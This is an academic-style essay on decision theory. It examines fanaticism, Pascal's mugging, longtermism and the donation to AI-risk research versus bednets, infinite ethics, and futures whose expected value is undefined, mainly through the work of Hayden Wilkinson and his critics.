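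The same reasoning works for any probability of reaching the large island, provided that enough people live there. If the probability is one in a billion, the island needs just over a billion people. Even someone who ignores small probabilities in their own life would presumably want the larger chance of rescue if nothing else were at stake. The discounter has to say that a choice can improve everyone's chances without being better overall, because it will almost certainly save nobody.

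### Pascal's mugging

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) retells Bostrom's story, in which a man in a dark alley tells Pascal that he has magical powers and offers him 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life for his wallet. If Pascal thinks the man has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of delivering, the expected gain is 1,000 happy days, which is surely worth a wallet. Bostrom's version appeals to self-interest, but a mugger could as easily promise to save lives.

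Fanaticism doesn't imply that Pascal should pay the mugger. It implies that some payoff would be large enough at a fixed probability, but the mugger's promise may become less believable as the payoff grows. Suppose he multiplies his offer by a million, to 10^24 days, and Pascal now thinks he is a billion times less likely to deliver, at 1 in 10^24. The expected gain falls from 1,000 days to one.

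But nothing guarantees that Pascal's confidence will fall so fast. The mugger claims that he can grant any finite amount of happy life. Suppose Pascal gives a fixed probability above zero to the mugger having this power and keeping his word, however much he promises. Then a fanatic has to hand over the wallet if the promised amount is large enough.

Kowalczyk suggests that we are reluctant to act on tiny probabilities because we can't estimate them precisely enough. Suppose a reliable expert says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, so that it saves 1.25 lives in expectation. If the probability could be off by just 1 in 100 quadrillion either way, the expected number of lives saved might be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. Even if Fanaticism is true, you can't be confident that the donation is better than saving one life for certain. An expected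 value theorist could reply that the middle of that range is still 1.25, so the margin of error explains why people feel unsure but doesn't by itself justify refusing to donate.

### Longtermism and AI catastrophe

Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in many of our most important choices, often relies on small probabilities. Kowalczyk cites Bostrom's suggestion that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of 1% might matter a hundred times as much as saving a million lives, because humanity could thrive on Earth for another billion years. That comparison implies about 10^16 future lives. Bostrom doesn't necessarily endorse the conclusion.

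Wilkinson's defence of Fanaticism does not discuss AI catastrophe. It comes closest to AI in Dyson's Wager, where future computers run human minds. Wilkinson assumes that those lives would matter as much as ours. Other philosophers connect the debate to existential risks such as AI.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, distinguishes a tiny probability from a tiny change in a moderate one. He compares reducing existential risks, including those from AI, to voting. Your candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning whether or not you vote, and your vote raises that chance very slightly. Similarly, he thinks there is a non-trivial probability of an existential catastrophe in the near term, and one person's efforts might lower it very slightly.

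Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that AI ends human history, and that $1 billion of research would reduce it to 4.9%. If every dollar helps equally, a $5,000 donation lowers the risk by five in a billion. The same money spent on bednets would save one life for certain. In expectation, the donation to research would save 40 lives if we count only the eight billion people alive today, and 50 million if we count 10^16 future lives.

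The table shows how much the donation to research is worth under several theories, measured in lives saved for certain and including future lives. The bednets are worth 1 under every theory.

| Theory | Value of the donation |
|---|---|
| Expected value theory | 50 million |
| Squared probabilities, applied to the difference you make | 0.25 |
| Squared probabilities, applied to how the world turns out | 95 million |
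| Ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 of extreme outcomes for the world | 50 million |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 of making a huge difference | 0 |
| Ignore chances below 1 in two quadrillion of making a huge difference | 50 million |

Fanaticism doesn't decide the case by itself, because it implies only that some number of future lives would be enough. The second theory in the table is fanatical but still ranks the bednets higher. It matters more whether we apply a theory to the difference the donor makes or to how the world turns out. Squaring probabilities makes a five-in-a-billion chance of making the difference almost worthless, but applied to the world as a whole, it nearly doubles the weight of raising humanity's chance of survival from 95% to 95.0000005%. The usual kind of discounting changes nothing when applied this way, because neither survival nor catastrophe is improbable.

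Barrett favours discounting small chances of making a huge difference, which lets the donor choose the bednets if the threshold is high enough. He admits that this view sometimes violates Stochastic Dominance. It also has an awkward result when many people follow it. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, each of 200,000 donors could ignore their own contribution, and together they would pass up the whole reduction from 5% to 4.9%.

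Tarsney turns a similar thought into an argument against anti-fanaticism, the view that some sure gain is always better than a small enough shift in probability, whatever is at stake. Suppose you would always take an extra year of happy life over a 0.1% shift in probability. You have one of 1,000 raffle tickets, each worth 1,001 happy years, but you don't know which one. Someone offers you a trade that adds a year to every ticket and then takes 1,001 years from one of them. You accept because the extra year is certain and the chance that your ticket loses 1,001 years is only 0.1%. After 1,000 such trades, one for each ticket, every ticket has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,001, so you are certain to end up with 1,000 years instead of 1,001.

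Tarsney, who doesn't conclude that Fanaticism is true, thinks people who dislike it should say that rationality requires neither the fanatical preference nor its opposite. On that view, a donor may choose the bednets over AI research, but may not adopt a rule of always choosing that way whatever the consequences.

The probability estimates may matter more than the theory. If the research also had a six-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps by speeding up AI development, the donation would do more harm than good in expectation. Tarsney mentions that all our choices may have substantial and almost equal chances of causing and preventing catastrophe. Fanaticism doesn't help a donor who can't tell which chance is larger, because it applies only once the probabilities are settled.

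A consistent fanatic would not necessarily end up working on AI either. Barrett points out that fanatics must accept Dyson's Wager, so they would have to spend their time looking for actions that make infinite value very slightly more likely. They could avoid this if the chances always cancelled out exactly, but Barrett thinks that would be "suspiciously convenient".

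## What if the value of the future is infinite, or has no expected value?

Barrett's consistent fanatic seeks tiny chances of infinite value, but Wilkinson thinks the universe probably contains infinite value already. This is a problem for totalists whatever they think about risk. The most widely accepted model of cosmology predicts that the universe will last forever, and the theory of cosmic inflation implies that it is also infinitely large. Either way, physicists expect it to contain infinitely many copies of every small-scale event, including happy and miserable lives.

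The total value of such a universe is infinite, or undefined if it contains both infinite good and infinite bad. Saving five people instead of one doesn't change that, so totalism seems to rank no act above another. Bostrom (2011) called this threat "infinitarian paralysis" in *Infinite ethics*. Wilkinson's thesis defends a wider group of theories, including any that tell us to do more good when no rights or special duties are at stake.

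Two infinite worlds are easy to compare if they differ in only finitely many lives. We can ignore everything they share and add up the differences. Saving five people instead of one gains five lives and loses one, for a net gain of four. Nearly every theory of infinite worlds accepts this method, but it doesn't help when a choice affects infinitely many lives.

### Places or people?

In *Infinite aggregation: expanded addition*, Wilkinson considers two principles for the harder cases. Under the first, one world is better than another if it has more value at some places and times and no less at any other. Under the second, one world is better than another if it is better for some people and worse for nobody, and two worlds are equally good if everyone does equally well in both. He shows that the principles conflict by imagining an infinite line of dancers who can perform either of two dances.

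| Place in line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dance: dancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| First dance: value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second dance: dancer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Second dance: value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In both dances, odd-numbered dancers get 1 and even-numbered dancers get 0, so the principle about people implies that the dances are equally good. But the third, seventh and eleventh places, and so on, have less value in the second dance, and no place has more. The principle about places therefore implies that the first dance is better.

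Wilkinson keeps the principle about places because the one about people leaves too many worlds incomparable. Suppose infinitely many people stand in a line, and you must let either every second person or every fifth person die. Call the resulting worlds Second and Fifth. Second is surely worse. But infinitely many people live and infinitely many die in both worlds, so we can describe two more, Second* and Fifth*, with the same patterns of deaths but with people in different places. We can rearrange the people so that Second* is better than Fifth for some people and worse for nobody, and the same is true of Second compared with Fifth*.

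Suppose that Fifth is at least as good as Second. Then Fifth* is at least as good as Second*, since the two pairs differ only in who is where. The principle about people then gives a circle: Second is better than Fifth*, which is at least as good as Second*, which is better than Fifth, which is at least as good as Second. So Fifth can't be at least as good as Second. A similar rearrangement rules out the reverse, so the two worlds are incomparable. Wilkinson adapts this argument from the philosopher Amanda Askell, who accepts the incomparability and keeps the principle about people.

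### Adding value outwards

Wilkinson's own method develops a 1997 proposal by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. To compare two worlds, we choose a point in space and time, add up the value within a certain distance of it in each world, and then keep increasing the distance. If one world's total eventually becomes larger than the other's and stays larger, whichever point we start from, that world is better.

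Suppose the people in the line stand one metre apart. Within 10 metres of the front, 5 people survive in Second and 8 in Fifth. Within 1,000 metres, the numbers are 500 and 800. If you measure from the fifth person instead, Second leads by 1 to 0 at first, but Fifth leads by 2 to 1 within a metre and stays ahead. Fifth is therefore better.

Sometimes neither world's running total stays ahead. Wilkinson imagines a queen choosing between two dates, half a year apart, for a festival that will take place every year forever. Each festival is worth 1, except that choosing the later date makes the first one worth 1.01. Counting forwards in time, the later date's total is 1 behind, then 0.01 ahead, then 0.99 behind, then 0.01 ahead, and so on forever. Wilkinson's revised rule also takes into account how large each lead is and how long it lasts. On a graph of the running difference, this is the area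 between the curve and zero. The later date loses about 0.49 units of area a year without limit, so the earlier date is better.

The main objection to this method is that location shouldn't matter. The method can rank a world as worse because happy people are spread further apart, even if nobody's life changes. Askell thinks ethics is about people, not about how value is arranged in space and time.

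Wilkinson replies that his view is still impartial in an important sense. Swapping the values at any finite number of places makes no difference, so unlike economists who discount the future, he doesn't count nearby people for more than distant ones. He also argues that nobody should be indifferent to every infinite rearrangement. An infinite rearrangement can turn the values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … into 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, …. But if the same people occupy the same places in both worlds, the first world is better for some people and worse for nobody.

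That reply shows that impartiality must have limits in infinite worlds, but it doesn't show that spacing matters when every individual does equally well. The argument that spacing matters is the case of the firing line, which convinces only people who find incomparability worse than caring about location. Relativity complicates this, because observers moving at different speeds disagree about distances in space and time. Wilkinson modifies his theory to deal with this problem in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*.

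### Lotteries over infinite worlds

A way of ranking infinite worlds does not by itself rank lotteries over them, since infinite worlds have no ordinary totals to average. Bostrom, Frank Arntzenius and Christopher Meacham proposed working out the expected value at each location and comparing the results as if they were worlds. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, objects with a case in which a new energy source gives a short burst of benefits, followed by pollution that does less and less harm but never ends. Nobody knows when the benefits will come. The table shows the effect on each person, in groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

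| Benefits reach | Probability | Group of 1 | Group of 2 | Group of 4 | Group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 1 | 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| Group of 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| Group of 4 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 |
| Group of 8 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Expected value | | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |

Everyone's expected value is positive, so the location-by-location method favours using the energy source. But whichever group benefits, each of the infinitely many groups after it loses 1 in total, so every possible outcome is infinitely worse than leaving the energy source alone. Wilkinson thinks a decision theory fails if it recommends a certain loss.

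He adds that the method's verdict depends on more than how good the outcomes are. In the first row, we could cancel the gain of 2 against the losses of the next two groups, which would leave the first seven people with zeros and the outcome exactly as good as before. If we do the same in every row, nobody's expected value is positive and the method's verdict reverses.

Wilkinson instead takes the differences in value between whole worlds, then takes the expectation of those differences. Suppose one lottery is equally likely to produce the worlds 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, … and 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …, while another produces 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, … for certain. Compared with the worst of these worlds, the best is ahead by 5 and the certain one by 2. The first lottery's expected lead is 2.5, so it is better than the second. In the energy case, every outcome of using the source is behind by an infinite amount, so using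 it is worse by this method.

When the differences are infinite, a stronger version of the rule compares their sizes. For example, one option might give a 50% chance of 3 at every location and otherwise 0 everywhere, while another gives 1, 0, 1, 0, … for certain. Moving from the certain outcome to the gamble's best outcome adds 2, 3, 2, 3, …, while moving from the gamble's worst outcome to the certain one adds only 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The first step is more than twice as large as the second, so the gamble is better. But the rule doesn't rank the options when it can't compare such steps, and how often that happens depends on the ranking of worlds it is combined with.

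Someone who cares about each person's prospects could still favour the energy source. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of infinite aggregation*, treat the conflict as a general paradox. In infinite worlds, two attractive principles conflict: that what is better for everyone is better overall, and that what is sure to turn out better is better.

### Chaos

Wilkinson's unpublished paper *Chaos, add infinitum* adds the problem of unpredictable effects. Helping someone across a road delays drivers, which changes when some of them conceive children and therefore which children exist. In a talk on the same argument, Wilkinson says that one person's movements alter the tidal forces on the Earth as if its mass had changed by up to six milligrams. Such a disturbance typically moves the planet by about a metre after 170 million years and by about a billion kilometres after 300 million years.

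Hilary Greaves answers that, in a finite world, such effects cancel out in expectation. If you know of no reason why they should be good rather than bad, their expected value is zero, and saving five people is still better than saving one. But this answer requires every possible outcome to have a value that we can compare with the others.

Wilkinson argues that, in an infinite world, chaos makes most ways of comparing outcomes fail. If we look only at how many people have each level of value, every outcome has infinitely many at every level, so all outcomes are equally good. If we look at who gains and who loses, the firing-line argument implies that outcomes are incomparable. Adding up the differences over time doesn't give either outcome a lasting lead. The running total starts with the lives saved and then moves up or down at random, and such a random walk returns to zero infinitely often.

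Wilkinson's solution is to use the area again. He says the area under a random walk is guaranteed to go to plus or minus infinity, so one outcome is always better, although we can't predict which. He concludes that we can keep our reasons to do good only if we let the location of value matter.

But the claim about the area is mistaken. Suppose each step adds or subtracts 1, and after a million steps the running total is 1,000 and the area is 580 million, which are typical sizes. Over the next 100 million steps, that total of 1,000 adds 100 billion to the area, but the new random steps typically add or subtract about 580 billion, so the area has about a 43% chance of ending up negative. The same reasoning applies to any running total, so the area keeps changing sign forever and the revised rule gives no verdict. On this model of chaos, Wilkinson's view has the same problem as the views he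 rejects.

Michelle Hutchinson, who responded to the talk, suggested another solution. We don't know whether the universe is infinite, and if an infinite universe gives us no guidance, perhaps we should act as if it is finite.

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, give a more developed answer and are tentatively positive about longtermism. They compare lotteries by the chance of each amount of value at each location. A location doesn't affect the comparison if its chances are the same whatever we do, so we can usually reason as if only the finite part of the universe that we can predictably affect existed. Their principle doesn't rank the options in the energy case, where the gains and losses both add up to infinity. They think predictable effects on infinitely many lives would probably strengthen the case for longtermism, but would also raise unsolved problems.

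### The Pasadena game

A lottery can have no expected value even if every possible outcome has finite value. One example is the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004. It uses the same coin tosses as the St Petersburg game, which has infinite expected value, but its prizes alternate between gains and losses.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
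| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Value | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 |
| Probability × value | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 |

If you add the bottom row from left to right, the sum approaches about 0.69. If you add the same numbers but take two gains for every loss, the sum approaches 1.04. With one gain for every two losses, it approaches 0.35, and other orders can give any total. This is possible because the gains alone add up to infinity, as do the losses. A lottery consists only of values and probabilities, so nothing in it makes one order correct.

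The Cauchy distribution from the ancient Egypt argument has no expected value either. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), Wilkinson argues that the same is true of the value of humanity's future. His simplest argument is that somebody might play a Pasadena game one day, and any nonzero chance of this leaves the future without an expected value. He doesn't rely on this argument, because we may know that nobody will play such a game.

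His main argument uses a model of the distant future in which humanity has spread into many separate clusters. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the clusters eventually can't affect one another, so no ordinary disaster can destroy them all. Each has some chance of dying out and at least as great a chance of founding another. Total value depends on how many years all the clusters survive, and the average year is equally likely to be good or bad.

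Wilkinson simplifies the result to what he calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density of value v is a / (b + |v|√|v|), where a and b are positive constants. In the tails, a future at least 100 times as good or as bad is only about 10 times less likely. The expected value of the good futures is therefore infinite, that of the bad ones is minus infinity, and the sum is undefined.

The model supports this less directly than Wilkinson suggests. It has such tails only if clusters multiply and die out at exactly the same rate. If they die out faster, the expected number of years is finite. If they multiply faster, they may survive forever, which reintroduces the infinite values that Wilkinson sets aside in this paper.

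Uncertainty about the rates restores his conclusion. Suppose a cluster's yearly chance of dying is greater than its yearly chance of multiplying. If the difference is 1 in 1,000, the cluster and its descendants survive for an average of 1,000 cluster-years in total. If the difference is 1 in a million, the average is a million. Someone who treats all small differences, down to zero, as equally likely gets an infinite average again, although every possible total is finite.

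Wilkinson's argument needs only a probability above zero that his model is true. A critic might object that such growth is physically impossible, or that some disaster could strike every cluster at once, but Wilkinson replies that we don't know this. If he is right, every act available to us has an undefined expected value, and expected value theory alone ranks no real act above another. It doesn't even imply that two breakfast cereals are equally good when the choice between them makes no difference to the future.

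### Extending expected value theory

Philosophers had already extended expected value theory to handle the Pasadena game, but Wilkinson finds that two of the best-known extensions fail here. Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory pairs the worst outcome of one lottery with the worst of the other, median with median, and so on, and takes the expected difference. Kenny Easwaran's weak expectation theory values a lottery at the average you would very probably get by playing it many times, but in the Aquila game that average never converges.

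Wilkinson's invariant value theory cuts off the best and worst outcomes, with an equal probability ε at each end. It takes the expected value of what is left and then lets ε shrink towards zero. In the Aquila game, the good and bad outcomes cancel at every stage, so the game's value is 0. A refined version of the theory applies the same cuts to the differences that Colyvan's theory uses, which lets it compare futures that are more likely to be good than bad.

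| Theory | Save a life now | Make a good future likelier | Reduce extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value theory | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Relative expectation theory | Better | Better | Silent |
| Weak expectation theory | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Invariant value theory, refined | Better | Better | Better if the future is likelier to be good |

Wilkinson defends cutting equal probabilities from both ends, which may seem arbitrary, on the grounds that only equal cuts give every symmetrical lottery the value at its centre. The refined theory also violates Independence, the principle that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which is better. He replies that any theory satisfying Independence here must violate some other very plausible condition. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) instead gives divergent sums precise infinite values from the hyperreal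 numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones.

Opponents of Fanaticism have an easier solution. With bounded utility, every lottery has an expected utility, including the Pasadena and Aquila games. Some unbounded scales that flatten quickly enough also work. Wilkinson's example, the square root of value, doesn't flatten quickly enough for the Aquila game, but the cube root does. He recognises that this advantage would be a new argument for sensitivity to risk if expected value theory had no workable extension. He also allows that invariant value theory might fail under more complicated models of the future.

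His solution has a more extreme consequence than Fanaticism. As an invented example, suppose that extinction has a value of 0 and that, if humanity survives, the probability of a future better than V is 0.6/√V and the probability of one worse than −V is 0.4/√V, for any V of at least 1. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 50.1% is then worth about 2 units if ε is 1 in 10,000, and about 20,000 if ε is 1 in 100 million. The value keeps growing as ε shrinks.

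Any increase in the chance of survival, however small, is therefore better than any finite benefit to people alive today. Fanaticism requires only that some prize be large enough to justify pursuing a tiny chance of it, but here the future is always large enough. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory implies this. But if the future is more likely to be bad than good, no finite benefit today could make up for even a slightly higher chance that humanity survives.
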